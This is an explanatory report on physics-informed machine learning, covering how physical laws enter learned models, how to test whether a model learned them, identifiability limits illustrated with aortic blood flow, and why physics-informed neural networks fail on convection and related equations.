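# Physics-informed machine learning: building physical laws into learned models and checking whether they were learned

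## What it means to give a model physics, and what it would mean for the model to have learned it

Physics-informed machine learning builds predictive models from measurements of a physical system and existing knowledge of it, such as its equation of motion, a quantity it conserves or a symmetry it has. Such knowledge is called a *physical prior* when it is supplied to a model before training. *Machine Learning with Physics Knowledge for Prediction* (Watson, Song et al., 2025) surveys these methods. The field's uses include weather forecasting, industrial fault monitoring, and inverse problems, which involve working back from observations to the hidden properties that produced them.

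### A pendulum and its law

One simple system is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A bob of mass m hangs from a pivot on a light rigid rod of length ℓ and swings without friction. Let θ be the angle between the rod and the vertical. Newton's laws then give

d²θ/dt² + (g/ℓ) sin θ = 0,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This is a *differential equation*: it ties a quantity to its own rates of change, here the angle to the angular acceleration. The equation alone does not fix where the bob is at a given moment. For that one also needs *initial conditions*, the angle and the angular velocity at the start. If a heavy rope takes the place of the rod, the unknown depends on the position along the rope as well as on time. The equation becomes a partial differential equation, and it needs *boundary conditions* too, which fix what happens at the ends of the rope. Nailing the top of the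 rope to a beam sets the value of the solution at that edge (a Dirichlet condition). Other conditions set its slope there (Neumann) or a mixture of value and slope (Robin).

Even with its conditions in place, the equation needs a solver before it can produce predictions, so Rudolph, Kurz and Rakitsch (2024) call it an implicit model in *Hybrid Modeling Design Patterns*. A numerical solver advances the state in many small time steps. Its output, or an exact solution where one exists, can serve as a *physics-based baseline*, the reference for judging a learned model.

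A *conservation law* names a quantity that stays constant during the motion. For the pendulum this is the energy,

E = ½ mℓ² (dθ/dt)² + mgℓ (1 − cos θ).

Differentiating E gives dE/dt = mℓ² (dθ/dt) × [d²θ/dt² + (g/ℓ) sin θ]. The bracket is the left-hand side of the equation of motion, so it is zero and E is constant. However, a model can satisfy a conservation law exactly and still get the motion wrong. For example, a bob frozen in mid-air at 30 degrees has constant energy because its velocity is zero, but no real pendulum behaves like that.

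Now for the learned model. It is a function with adjustable numbers, its *weights*, usually a neural network: layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. *Training* adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. With N measured angles θᵢ at times tᵢ, and θ_w(t) for the output of a network with weights w, the plainest choice is the mean squared error:

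data loss = (1/N) Σ (θ_w(tᵢ) − θᵢ)².

This network takes a time and returns an angle, so it represents one particular swing. A *learned simulator* instead takes the current angle and velocity and returns their values a moment later. Repeatedly feeding its outputs back in extends the prediction further in time.

A *symmetry* is a change that turns every possible motion into another possible motion. For example, reflecting a pendulum's swing left to right gives another swing the pendulum could have made. A good simulator F should then satisfy F(−θ, −v) = −F(θ, v), where v is the angular velocity, so that reflecting the input also reflects the output. This property is called *equivariance*. Its general form is f(T(x)) = T(f(x)) for a transformation T, though the output may instead undergo a different transformation that corresponds to T. If the output should not change, as with the energy of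 a reflected swing, the property is *invariance*, f(T(x)) = f(x).

Noether's theorem (1918) states that every continuous symmetry has a matching conserved quantity in systems whose motion can be derived from a single energy-like function (a Lagrangian or Hamiltonian). A frictionless pendulum, for example, swings the same way no matter when one starts it, and the matching quantity is energy. Outside such systems, a symmetry does not guarantee conservation. A pendulum with friction also swings the same way no matter when one starts it, but it loses energy. A learned simulator whose inputs leave out the clock time can lose energy too. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (Heightman and Płodzień, 2025) therefore goes too far in stating that a network invariant under a symmetry must conserve the matching quantity.

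### Where the physics can go in

The training data are the least intrusive place to add physics. One can record swings that cover the whole range of interest, add simulated swings, or add a mirror image of each recording.

The loss is the next place. Put the network's output into the equation of motion and something is usually left over:

r(t) = d²θ_w/dt² + (g/ℓ) sin θ_w.

This leftover is the *residual*, and it is zero everywhere only if the output satisfies the equation. One computes it at a chosen set of times, the *collocation points*, and trains on

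total loss = data loss + λ × (average of r² over the collocation points),

where λ sets how much the law counts against the data. Heightman and Płodzień work through this construction for a damped spring. It makes the law a *soft constraint*: training pushes the model towards the law, but the model can break it. The loss never quite reaches zero in practice, and whatever remains can include a violation of the law. A *physics-informed neural network*, or PINN, is a network that represents the solution of a differential equation and trains on its residual in this way.

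A *hard constraint* goes into the form of the model instead. Suppose the pendulum starts at angle θ₀ with velocity v₀, and write

θ_w(t) = θ₀ + v₀t + t² N_w(t),

where N_w is an ordinary smooth network. At t = 0 the last term vanishes and so does its rate of change. The output therefore starts at the right angle with the right velocity whatever values the weights take, even before any training. It may do anything at all afterwards.

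Finally, one can keep an explicit physics model and couple a network to it, forming a *hybrid model*. In the simplest pattern Rudolph and colleagues describe, the prediction is the physics model's output plus a learned correction. For example, a solver might compute the frictionless swing while the network adds the effect of a sticky pivot.

The older vocabulary comes from a 2021 review by Karniadakis and colleagues in *Nature Reviews Physics*. It distinguishes observational bias, where physics enters through the data, from inductive bias, where it enters through the architecture, and learning bias, where it enters through the training process. *Pure and physics-guided deep learning approaches for spatio-temporal groundwater level prediction* (2026) still uses these labels, as does *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review of work on predicting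 wear and failure in machines. Nearly all the learning-bias work in that review adds terms to the loss. One study instead wrote its constraints into the weight updates, so the optimiser is another possible entry point, though hardly anyone has tried it.

In machine learning, "inductive bias" generally means a method's tendency to prefer some functions over others when the data allow several. The term is awkward as a label for the architecture alone, so this report uses the general sense from here on. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) lists the loss, the activation functions, data augmentation and even the learning rate among the sources of inductive bias. Every method has such preferences. A network with no physics built in has them too, but nobody chose them to suit physical systems.

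The newer account, from Watson and colleagues, sorts methods by whether the physics enters through datasets, objectives or models. It also treats data from many related systems as a form of physical knowledge. Train on a hundred pendulums of different lengths and the model can pick up what they have in common, then adapt to a new one from a few swings. For symmetries the survey separates four routes, and the pendulum shows how they differ. Say a network must predict the period of a swing from the release angle, which should not depend on the side of release:

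- average the network's outputs for θ₀ and −θ₀ (model-based);
- give the network only the size of the angle, without its sign (feature-based);
- add a mirrored copy of every measurement (data-based);
- penalise any difference between the outputs for θ₀ and −θ₀ (objective-based).

Averaging a model's outputs for an input and its mirror image, or dropping the input's sign, makes the mirror symmetry exact, while mirrored training data and penalties only encourage it. The same prior can therefore be hard or soft, depending on where in the model or its training we impose it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) orders the field by how methods impose such priors, from soft penalties through hard architectural constraints to hybrid schemes.

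### What people hope to gain

The first reason is that data are often scarce. Many curves pass through ten measured angles, but few of them also come close to satisfying the pendulum equation, so the equation greatly narrows the search during training. The second reason is extrapolation. As Rudolph and colleagues point out, a model from first principles carries over to new conditions as long as its assumptions hold. There is no similar basis for extrapolating from a purely data-driven model. The third reason is that people want physically plausible outputs. An engineer may accept a forecast that is two per cent off, but is less likely to accept one in which the pendulum bob gains height on every swing.

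All three gains depend on the prior being right. Real pendulums have friction, so the more heavily a modeller enforces the frictionless equation, the worse the model will fit them. Symmetries can fail too. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* notes that the finite resolution of detectors can break an expected symmetry in the data, and a model with that symmetry as a hard constraint then cannot represent the desired function. A camera mounted slightly off-centre would break the symmetry in the pendulum data in the same way. A soft constraint lets the model fit such data, but it also lets the model break a law that does hold. Specific laws also make methods harder to reuse. In *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, putting a detailed law in the loss ties the method to one kind of machine.

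### Four things "it learned the physics" can mean

Supplying a prior does not settle what the model has learned. Heightman and Płodzień make the point with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment about someone who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for the symbols, without understanding a word. Building a symmetry into a network, they warn, does not give it an understanding of the process. "Understanding" is hard to test, though. It helps to break the phrase into claims that one can check:

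1. The model's outputs obey the law on data like its training data.
2. Its outputs obey the law on data unlike its training data, or *out of distribution*.
3. Its internal computation uses the quantities in the law.
4. It can apply the law to new tasks.

A model can meet the first and fail the rest. For example, a network trained on recordings of a one-metre pendulum, released from rest at angles up to 10 degrees, could become a lookup table that predicts the swing from a new angle by blending the nearest recorded swings. Its outputs would still obey the law to within a tiny error, because sin θ is almost equal to θ at small angles. This makes the equation almost linear, and a weighted sum of solutions to a linear equation is also a solution. The average of the 4-degree and 6-degree swings, for instance, is very nearly the 5-degree swing.

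If the same pendulum starts at 90 degrees, the model can only scale up the small swings in its table, which all take about 2.01 seconds, while the real swing takes 2.37. After seven seconds, the model puts the bob near one end of its arc when the real bob is near the other. No step in the model uses gravity, the length of the rod or the acceleration. Because it only blends stored curves, it also can't calculate the tension in the rod or where the bob would land if the rod snapped, although both follow from the same mechanics as the swing.

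Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Showing that a model obeys the law on familiar data requires testing it on new swings from the same range and checking both the prediction error and the residual, because either can be small while the other is large. A ripple of a thousandth of a radian at 100 radians per second would be invisible on a plot of the angle. But it would add as much as 10 radians per second squared to the acceleration, whose true peak for a 10-degree swing is about 1.7. Conversely, a model that predicts a bob hanging motionless at the bottom has a residual of exactly zero but is wrong for every release.

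Testing whether a model obeys a law on unfamiliar data requires deliberately chosen cases, such as wider swings, longer runs or other rod lengths, and a baseline that is reliable for those cases. Unfamiliarity is a matter of degree, and success at 20 degrees is weak evidence of success at 150. Hard constraints are the exception because they hold everywhere by construction, but they guarantee only the property built in. A simulator with exact mirror symmetry keeps that symmetry at 150 degrees, but its predicted period there may still be badly wrong.

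Outputs alone cannot establish which quantities a model uses. Small swings measured at equal intervals Δt satisfy a neat rule:

next angle = 2 cos(Δt √(g/ℓ)) × current angle − previous angle.

For a given pendulum and interval, the cosine factor is a fixed number. A network that had found this rule could predict a small swing far past the end of any training recording without computing a velocity, a force or an energy. Watson and colleagues explain that measurements leave some freedom in how to define a system's internal state, so a model can predict well with dynamics that do not reflect the physical laws. Evidence that a network has learned the laws therefore has to come from inside it. A common tool is the *linear probe*, a linear model fitted to the network's internal activations to test whether a quantity such as velocity can be read from them. The network may not use that quantity in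 its prediction, so a stronger test is to alter the activations that encode velocity and check whether the output changes as the law requires.

The rule above is mathematically the small-angle law in another form, but the two differ in use when the task changes. Someone with the equation can account for a longer rod by changing ℓ, while someone with only the fixed number has to measure again. Evidence for the fourth claim therefore comes from tasks that depend on the same law but require a different output, such as the tension in the rod. A network trained on angles usually needs some extra training before it can output a tension, so the fair comparison is with a network that gets the same extra training but has never been trained on pendulums. If the first network needs as many examples as the second, its earlier training gave it nothing it could reuse. Researchers have run tests of this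 kind on networks trained to predict planetary orbits, where the law is Newton's law of gravitation.

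## Checking before training that the inputs can determine the answer

Suppose someone photographs a pendulum at 5 degrees to the right and wants a network to predict its angular velocity from the photograph. The bob could be swinging left or right, fast or slow, and the photograph would look the same. A network returns one output for each input, so it cannot be right in all these cases. Adding the total energy to the inputs determines the speed but not the direction of the swing, because the energy formula contains the square of the velocity.

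A quantity is *identifiable* if the information supplied determines it uniquely. The velocity is not identifiable from the photograph alone, and adding the energy determines it only up to a sign. A second photograph, taken a moment later, would determine both speed and direction.

### An error floor that training cannot lower

Let X be the inputs, Y the quantity wanted and f(X) the prediction of any model at all. The average squared error splits into two parts:

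E[(f(X) − Y)²] = E[(f(X) − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − Y)²].

Here E is the average over all cases, and m(X) is the average of Y over the cases that share the input X. Better training, more data or a better architecture can shrink the first part. The second part does not contain f, so changing the model cannot affect it. For a pendulum with known speed v, equally likely to be swinging either way, m(X) is zero and the second part is v². The network with the lowest possible squared error therefore predicts zero velocity, even though the bob is moving in every case.

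Adding the equation of motion to the loss does not help, because both swings obey it. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) make the same point about inverse problems, where physics constraints narrow the set of possible solutions but do not, in general, make the solution unique. The pendulum equation contains g and ℓ only as the ratio g/ℓ, and it does not contain the mass. A PINN fitted to measured angles can therefore recover the ratio but not g and ℓ separately, however good the fit. In *The curse of dimensionality*, Penuela and Ouerdane (2025) report such a failure with RC low-pass filters, which are simple circuits of resistors and capacitors. Their PINNs predicted the circuits' behaviour accurately but could not recover unique parameter values when more than two were unknown. Hybrid models have a similar problem when either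 the physics component or the network can account for an effect.

Missing inputs and failed training have different remedies, so it helps to know which is causing the error. *Dimensionless learning based on information* (Yuan and Lozano-Durán, 2025) estimates the error floor, the lowest error any model could reach with the given inputs, from data without choosing a model. It uses mutual information, I, which measures how much the inputs reveal about the output. The normalised floor is e^(−I), which is 1 when the inputs reveal nothing and 0 when they determine the output exactly. For friction in turbulent pipe flow, the floor was 40% when the only input was the wall's roughness relative to the pipe's diameter, and 20% when it was the Reynolds number (the ratio of inertial to viscous effects). With both inputs, the floor was close to zero.

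Yuan and Lozano-Durán also trained three networks to predict the heat flowing into a rough wall from supersonic air, using the same two inputs for each. They scored each network by dividing the floor by its actual error. The networks with 9, 120 and 781 adjustable parameters scored 30%, 65% and 98%. The first two were too small. The third network's error was already so close to the floor that a larger network using those inputs could barely have reduced it.

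Simpler statistics serve the same purpose. *A simple measure of conditional dependence* (Azadkia and Chatterjee, 2019) proposes a coefficient that approaches 1 in large samples only if the output is a function of the inputs. *Efficient estimation of measures of functional dependence* (2026) develops estimation theory for a broader class of such measures.

Yuan and Lozano-Durán warn that their estimates from data can be inconclusive when there are many inputs and too few samples. A more serious problem is that any such estimate describes the data set and may not hold beyond it. If every recording came from the same rod, the period would depend only on the release angle. The check would pass, but the model would fail on rods of other lengths.

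### A seven-step audit

Physics can sometimes answer the question before there are any data. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *Input-schema identifiability limits in physics-informed surrogates for mechanics-governed flow*, set out an audit:

1. List the inputs that the model will have when in use.
2. Define the target.
3. Find a simplified physical model that splits the target into components.
4. Classify each component. The inputs may determine it, determine it up to an ambiguity such as a sign, or leave it open until someone supplies boundary conditions or other information.
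5. Design versions of the model that receive the missing components as extra inputs, copied from the true answer.
6. Train these versions and check that each error falls only when the relevant component is present.
7. Change the architecture or the training without adding information, and check that the errors persist.

The first four steps need only pencil and paper. The other three test whether the analysis was right.

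Their main example is blood flow in the aorta, the body's largest artery. The inputs describe the shape of the vessel, and the target is the velocity of the blood at every point inside it. For smooth flow in a long, narrow tube, the velocity is approximately

u = [Q(t) / πR(s)²] × f(r/R(s)) × T(s).

Here s is the distance along the vessel's centreline, R(s) is the radius there, and T(s) is the unit vector along the centreline. Q(t) is the volume of blood passing per second, and f describes how the speed varies with the distance r from the centreline. In steady flow f is 2(1 − r²/R²), so blood at the centre moves at twice the average speed and blood at the wall is stationary.

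The vessel's shape gives R and T but not the flow rate Q. In a vessel of radius 1 cm, a flow of 80 cm³ per second means an average speed of about 25 cm per second, and three times the flow means about 76. So the shape determines the line along which the blood moves, but the speed also depends on the inflow. If the flow reverses, every velocity changes sign while the shape and the speeds stay the same, so even shape and speed together don't determine the sign.

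### What happened when they supplied the missing parts

Cieślak and Czyżewski used simulated flows in 46 patients' aortas, with 37 for training, four for validation and only five for testing. They also used 34 pulsating flows in straight, rigid tubes, for which an exact formula exists, and kept six of those for testing. They trained a graph network, which passes information between neighbouring points of a mesh, on each data set with four sets of inputs and three random seeds.

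| Added to the shape | Angular error, patients | Speed error, patients | Reversed, patients | Reversed, tubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7° | 0.433 | 16% | 33% |
| True speed | 62.0° | 0.474 | 24% | 24% |
| True signed direction | 3.2° | 0.161 | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 3.9° | 0.162 | 0% | 0% |

The "reversed" columns give the share of points, among the fastest fifth, where the prediction pointed backwards. As expected from the analysis, supplying the signed direction removed the reversals and nearly all the angular error, while supplying the speed did not. The results followed the same pattern with a second, simpler type of graph network.

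The fall from 46 degrees to 3 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the direction is part of the answer and the network only has to copy it from input to output. According to the formula, the centreline and a single sign for the whole vessel should be enough to determine the answer. Giving the network only those inputs would be a much harder test.

Cieślak and Czyżewski ran half of that test. They gave a shape-only network the centreline direction at every point instead of a single axis for the whole aorta, and the median angular error stayed at about 35 degrees. The predicted direction was reversed at about 14% of the fastest points. If the sign had been the only problem, the predictions at the other points would have been within a few degrees of the truth, and so would the median. Most of the error must therefore have another source. Either the network used the centreline poorly, or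 the blood did not follow it.

The second explanation is plausible. The formula assumes that curvature causes little sideways flow, and Cieślak and Czyżewski check this with a "Dean number" equal to the vessel's radius times its curvature. The usual Dean number also depends on the fluid's speed and viscosity, and in the aorta it can be large even when their version is small. Comparing the centreline with the simulated velocities, without any network, would show how accurate the formula is.

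The reversals in patients are also unlikely to come from missing information. The network predicts velocity averaged over a heartbeat, and on average blood flows away from the heart in everyone. The shape of an aorta shows which end joins the heart, so the inputs should determine the sign. The network still gets 16% of the points backwards, probably because it learned too little from 37 examples. In the tubes, the sign cannot be determined from the inputs because the flows start at a random moment in the cycle and run forwards as often as backwards. A model that cannot infer the sign should be wrong half the time. The measured 33% is lower, but with six test tubes this could easily be luck.

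The speed results do not fit the analysis. In the formula, speed depends on the inflow, yet supplying the exact speed made the speed error slightly worse, while supplying the direction cut it by more than half. Extra information cannot raise the lowest achievable error, so the first result is a training failure, as Cieślak and Czyżewski accept. The second may have the same cause as the motionless bob. When the direction is uncertain, short velocity vectors give the lowest squared error, so the predicted speeds are too low until the direction is known.

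One of Cieślak and Czyżewski's tests avoids training failures by using the best possible predictor in place of a trained network. The test concerns a substance that spreads out while a current carries it along. Over 6,000 random boundary conditions, the predictor got the orientation wrong half the time without an orientation input and never with one. However, this result follows from the formula used to generate the cases, and they acknowledge that only the patient data could have contradicted their simplified physics.

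### Mass conservation that came from the data

Blood is almost incompressible, so as much must flow out of any small region as flows in. The *divergence* of the velocity measures the imbalance and should be zero. The networks' predictions on the patient data seemed to satisfy this condition, although the loss had no term for it. The normalised divergence was 0.0027 with both extra inputs and 0.0035 with the shape alone, compared with 0.0021 in the simulations.

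However, the shape-only network achieved this low divergence with velocities that pointed an average of 46 degrees away from the correct direction. Low divergence therefore does not show that a flow is correct, just as zero residual does not show that a swing is correct.

On the tubes, where the exact flow has no divergence, Cieślak and Czyżewski report that the predicted divergence was about 100 times too large, even for networks that were given both the true direction and the true speed. (Their rounded figures, 10⁻⁴ for the true flow and 10⁻¹ for the predictions, imply a factor of 1,000.) They conclude that the apparent conservation on patient data came from a pattern in that data and that the network had not learned the law.

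They are right that training on velocities alone does not guarantee that a network conserves mass. But they trained separate networks for the tubes, so the experiment does not show a network conserving mass on patients and then failing to do so elsewhere. Their method of estimating divergence also gave 0.12 on a mass-conserving flow with 10% random noise, about the same as for the tube predictions. Ordinary prediction errors of that size would therefore be enough to explain the excess.

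A network built to output only divergence-free flows would conserve mass everywhere. It would still need the inflow as an input to determine which flow is correct, because if a flow u conserves mass, so do 2u and −u.

### Undetermined does not mean unpredictable

Cieślak and Czyżewski call it obvious that shape alone cannot determine a flow that depends on the inflow. The error floor is also a standard result. They add the breakdown by component, which modellers can use to decide what to measure. A record of the inflow over time would supply both speed and sign. The phase of the heartbeat could supply only the sign, and a penalty on divergence would supply neither. *Graph Deep Learning for Intracranial Aneurysm Blood Flow Simulation and Risk Assessment* (2025) describes a model that has the missing information. Its inputs include statistics about the inflow, and its training simulations used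 five inflow patterns. Its predictions stayed within 5% of the simulations on the main measures.

The breakdown also helps to interpret headline scores. On a set of simulated bent tubes, Cieślak and Czyżewski's shape-only network predicted the pressure drop better than the network with both extra inputs, although its angular error was 11 times as large.

The blood-flow analysis covers smooth flow in slender, roughly round vessels, but not turbulent flow in aneurysms or flow in tightly curved coronary branches. Cieślak and Czyżewski have run the audit only on networks they trained themselves. Other targets need their own simplified formulas, which may not exist for many of them.

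A model can sometimes predict an answer approximately even when the inputs do not fully determine it. In *CE-MRA-FLOWnet*, Dushfunian, Berhane and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict blood velocity at the peak of the heartbeat from anatomical scans, with separate networks for patients with two-leaflet and three-leaflet aortic valves. In 265 test patients, the predicted peak velocities differed from the measured ones by 10.6 to 12.7% on average, depending on the region. The scans do not record the inflow, but valve disease affects both the flow and, over time, the shape of the aorta, so the shape can help predict the flow among these patients. The sign of the velocity is not ambiguous, because the blood is flowing forwards at that moment.

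Some of this accuracy comes from patients being alike. In the descending aorta, the measured peaks averaged 1.13 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.26, so predicting the average for every patient would be off by roughly 20%, compared with 12.7% for the network. In the ascending aorta, where patients differ much more, predicting the average would be off by about 30%, compared with 10.6% for the network, so the scans clearly help. However, all the patients came from one centre, and three of the authors declare commercial interests.

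This does not contradict the theorem, because Cieślak and Czyżewski count a quantity as identifiable only if a model can recover it for every permitted inflow, while a clinic may accept a small average error over its own patients. The floor is an average over a population of cases, so it can be low if shape and inflow are closely related in that population. The same applies to simulated data. Pajaziti, Montalt-Tordera and colleagues (2023), in *Shape-driven deep neural networks for fast acquisition of aortic 3D pressure*, used 3,000 simulations of flow through synthetic aortas and report an average velocity error of 3.99% on 200 test shapes. If all the simulations in such a set follow one rule for the inflow, the shape determines the flow within the set. A low error then does not measure accuracy for other inflows, such as the much faster flow through the same aorta when a patient climbs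 stairs.

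## Writing the law into the training loss

One can train a PINN without a single recorded solution, as long as the equation and its initial and boundary conditions determine the answer.

### From an equation to a loss

The convection equation, ∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0, is a common test. It describes a pattern u, such as a concentration of dye, moving at speed β without changing shape. If the pattern starts as sin x on a loop of length 2π, the solution is sin(x − βt). Training a PINN to find it takes six steps:

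1. Choose a network u_w(x, t) as the trial solution. Its inputs are a position and a time, and its output is the value of u there. Four layers of 50 to 128 neurons are typical, with a smooth activation function such as tanh, because the equation needs derivatives.
2. Compute those derivatives by *automatic differentiation*, in which software applies the chain rule to every operation in the network. For a single neuron c tanh(at + b), this gives ca[1 − tanh²(at + b)]. There is no step size, so the only error is rounding.
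3. Choose collocation points and compute the residual r = ∂u_w/∂t + β ∂u_w/∂x at each one.
4. Compute how far the network is from the initial condition, u_w(x, 0) = sin x, and from the boundary condition, u_w(0, t) = u_w(2π, t).
5. Square these errors, average them and add them up, with a weight λ for each kind.
6. Adjust the network's weights w to reduce the total.

The full loss is

L(w) = λ_r (1/N_r) Σ r(x_k, t_k)²
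  + λ_i (1/N_i) Σ [u_w(x_j, 0) − sin x_j]²
  + λ_b (1/N_b) Σ [u_w(0, t_m) − u_w(2π, t_m)]²
  + λ_d (1/N_d) Σ [u_w(x_n, t_n) − u_n]².

The last term compares the network's output with measurements u_n and can be omitted if there are none. The original PINN recipe sets the other weights to 1.

For the last step, most people use Adam, which follows the gradient with a separate step size for each weight, or L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss from its recent steps. L-BFGS usually does better on PINNs because the derivatives in the residual make the loss very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. An optimiser that ignores curvature makes little progress along the flat directions.

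In the inverse form, a coefficient of the equation is unknown, and training adjusts it along with the network's weights. The measurements are then essential. For the decay equation u′ = −ku with u(0) = 1, every value of k has a solution with zero residual, so the equation alone cannot determine k. A single measurement, u(0.5) = 0.37, gives k ≈ 2.

### A loss of zero with the wrong answer

The loss measures the residual only at the collocation points. A trial solution with two adjustable numbers is enough to show why this matters. Take u′ = −2u with u(0) = 1, whose solution is e^(−2t), and try

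u(t) = 1 + at + bt².

This satisfies the initial condition for any a and b. Its residual is

r(t) = u′ + 2u = (a + 2) + 2(a + b)t + 2bt².

With collocation points at t = 0 and t = 1, the residual is zero at both points only if a = −2 and b = 1, so training ends at u = (1 − t)² with a loss of exactly zero. Between the points, however, the residual is −2t(1 − t), which reaches −0.5 at t = 0.5, and u(1) is 0 instead of 0.135.

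With a third collocation point at t = 0.5, the two parameters a and b have to satisfy three conditions. The loss is smallest at a ≈ −1.77 and b ≈ 0.85, where it equals 0.044 and u(1) ≈ 0.082. The answer is more accurate than it was with two points, even though the loss is higher.

The error also shows in the slope of the residual. For (1 − t)², the residual is zero at both t = 0 and t = 1, but its slope is −2 at t = 0 and 2 at t = 1. A penalty on the slope would have exposed the problem without an extra point.

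### Unequal gradients, the zero solution and high frequencies

Even with plenty of collocation points, the terms of the loss can pull with very different strengths. Suppose that early in training the network can produce only c sin x, a pattern that does not move. For β = 50 the residual is 50c cos x, and with all weights at 1 the loss is

1250c² + ½(c − 1)².

At c = 0.5, the gradient of the equation term is 1250 and that of the initial-condition term is −0.5. The minimum is at c = 1/2501, so training almost erases the pattern. For β = 1, the minimum would be at c = 1/2. A modeller can counter this by raising λ_i, or by adjusting the weights during training to keep the gradients comparable.

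The flat pattern, u = 0, is also a *trivial solution*. Like the motionless pendulum bob, it has zero residual everywhere. Only the initial condition rules it out, and that condition applies at just one edge of the domain.

Networks also tend to fit slow variations before fast ones, which is known as *spectral bias*. At a fixed position, the value oscillates about eight times per unit of time when β = 50, compared with about a sixth of an oscillation when β = 1. A faster current therefore makes the target harder to fit, in addition to unbalancing the loss. A common remedy is to give the network sines and cosines of its inputs, so that it has fast variations to build on from the start.

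### The failures of 2021

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, showed how easily PINNs fail, using three simple equations with known solutions. The first was convection. The second was the reaction equation, ∂u/∂t = ρu(1 − u), which describes growth towards a limit, and the third added a diffusion term, ν ∂²u/∂x², to the reaction equation. The team trained each network at least ten times from different random starts.

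The relative error on the convection equation was 75% at β = 20, 90% at β = 30 and 96% at β = 40. A network that outputs zero everywhere would have an error of 100%. On the reaction-diffusion equation with ρ = 5, the error rose from 51% at ν = 2 to 96% at ν = 6. On the reaction equation alone, networks predicted nearly the same value everywhere at high ρ.

The networks were large enough to represent the solutions. Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained the same architecture at a low β and then raised β gradually, starting each network from the previous trained one. This "curriculum" cut the error at β = 30 from 90% to 2%. For reaction with diffusion, they solved for one short time interval after another, as a numerical solver would, and the error at ν = 6 fell from 96% to under 2%.

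### Four explanations

Krishnapriyan and colleagues attributed the failure to the shape of the loss. They moved the trained weights along the two directions of greatest curvature and plotted the loss. The surface was smooth at β = 1 and became more rugged as β grew. They concluded that the optimiser had become stuck in a local minimum with a high loss. Giving the equation less weight in the loss made the surface smoother, but the resulting solutions did not satisfy the equation. The plots cover only two directions out of thousands, so they cannot show that the optimiser had no path to a lower loss.

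Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, took a network that had failed on convection in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, and continued training it in double precision, which keeps about 16. Over 2,000 more iterations, the loss kept falling and the error dropped steeply. Because the loss did not have to rise first, no barrier separated the failed network from the solution.

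They trace the early stop to a rule in L-BFGS, which in the standard software ends the run when updates become smaller than 10⁻⁷. In single precision, the next number after 1 is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ higher, so smaller updates to a weight near 1 are lost to rounding and the optimiser stops before it has converged. Lower precision also brought the failures back in two newer architectures that had seemed to fix them.

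In *Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling*, Daw, Bu and colleagues (2022) propose that the correct solution has to spread inwards from the edges of the domain during training, because the loss contains the correct values only there. The spread stops if the interior settles on a trivial solution first. They compared convection at β = 10 and β = 50. The training loss fell in both cases, but the error fell only at β = 10. At β = 50, the residuals became extremely uneven, with high values in narrow regions where the correct solution met the trivial one.

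Their remedy, R3, keeps the collocation points with above-average residuals and replaces the rest with new random ones at every iteration. With 1,000 points, it cut the error at β = 50 from 109% to 2%.

The newest explanation is overfitting, fitting the training points at the expense of everything between them. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, plotted the residual of failed networks. It was large between the collocation points and dipped at the points themselves, as in the (1 − t)² example. They also computed the loss on 10,000 random points not used in training. In the failed runs, the training loss fell while this test loss stayed high.

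Their best evidence against the precision explanation comes from the wave equation. Double precision had worked on a grid of 10,201 points, but it failed on a grid of 144. When they penalised the slope of every residual in the loss, training succeeded on the same 144 points. On convection, an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights made training work in single precision. So double precision is neither sufficient nor always necessary.

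The table gives the relative errors on the four equations that both teams used. The first three columns of figures are from Xu and colleagues, who used about 10,000 points, and the last is from Andersen and Matsubara, who used between 444 and 4,396. The Allen–Cahn equation describes two phases separating, with sharp boundaries between them.

| Equation | Loss, single precision | Error, single precision | Error, double precision | Error, double precision and slope penalty |
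|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 50 | 0.013 | 76% | 0.7% | 0.0005% |
| Reaction, ρ = 5 | 0.20 | 98% | 5% | 0.003% |
| Wave | 0.017 | 28% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.47 | 97% | 5% | 0.04% |

The slope penalty saves less than the point counts suggest. For an equation in one space dimension and time, it adds two conditions at every interior point, so 144 points give 432 conditions. Andersen and Matsubara also allowed up to a million L-BFGS iterations and took the competing results from the earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods with the same iteration limit. Still, an improvement of ten times or more on every equation is hard to attribute to training time alone.

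### How far the explanations conflict

Overfitting and slow spread turn out to be closely related. Follow a point that moves with the pattern, x = x₀ + βt. Along its path the network's output changes at the rate

d/dt u_w(x₀ + βt, t) = ∂u_w/∂t + β ∂u_w/∂x = r.

If the output starts at the correct value and later drops to zero, the residual along the way must add up to the whole drop. On a 20 × 20 grid, neighbouring times are 1/19 apart, and a flexible enough network can fit the drop between two of them. The training loss is then zero, while the mean squared residual over the whole domain is at least 9.5. The drop is the narrow region of high residual that Daw and colleagues describe, and it can persist because it lies between collocation points.

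Leiteritz and Pflüger (2021), in *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, had already seen this with a mass on a spring. With 68 random collocation points, their PINN reproduced the oscillation. With 32, it followed the oscillation until a wide gap between two points, then went flat. Penalising the steepest slope of the squared residual fixed this. Spacing the points evenly also helped because it left no wide gaps, and with both changes 12 points were enough.

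Daw and colleagues found an error of 107% on convection at β = 30 when they trained with 1,000 fixed points. When they instead drew new points uniformly at random at every iteration, the error fell to 1.4%. A network cannot memorise points that keep changing, so overfitting probably caused most of that failure. At β = 50, however, redrawing the points still left an error of 57%, so something else must also have been wrong.

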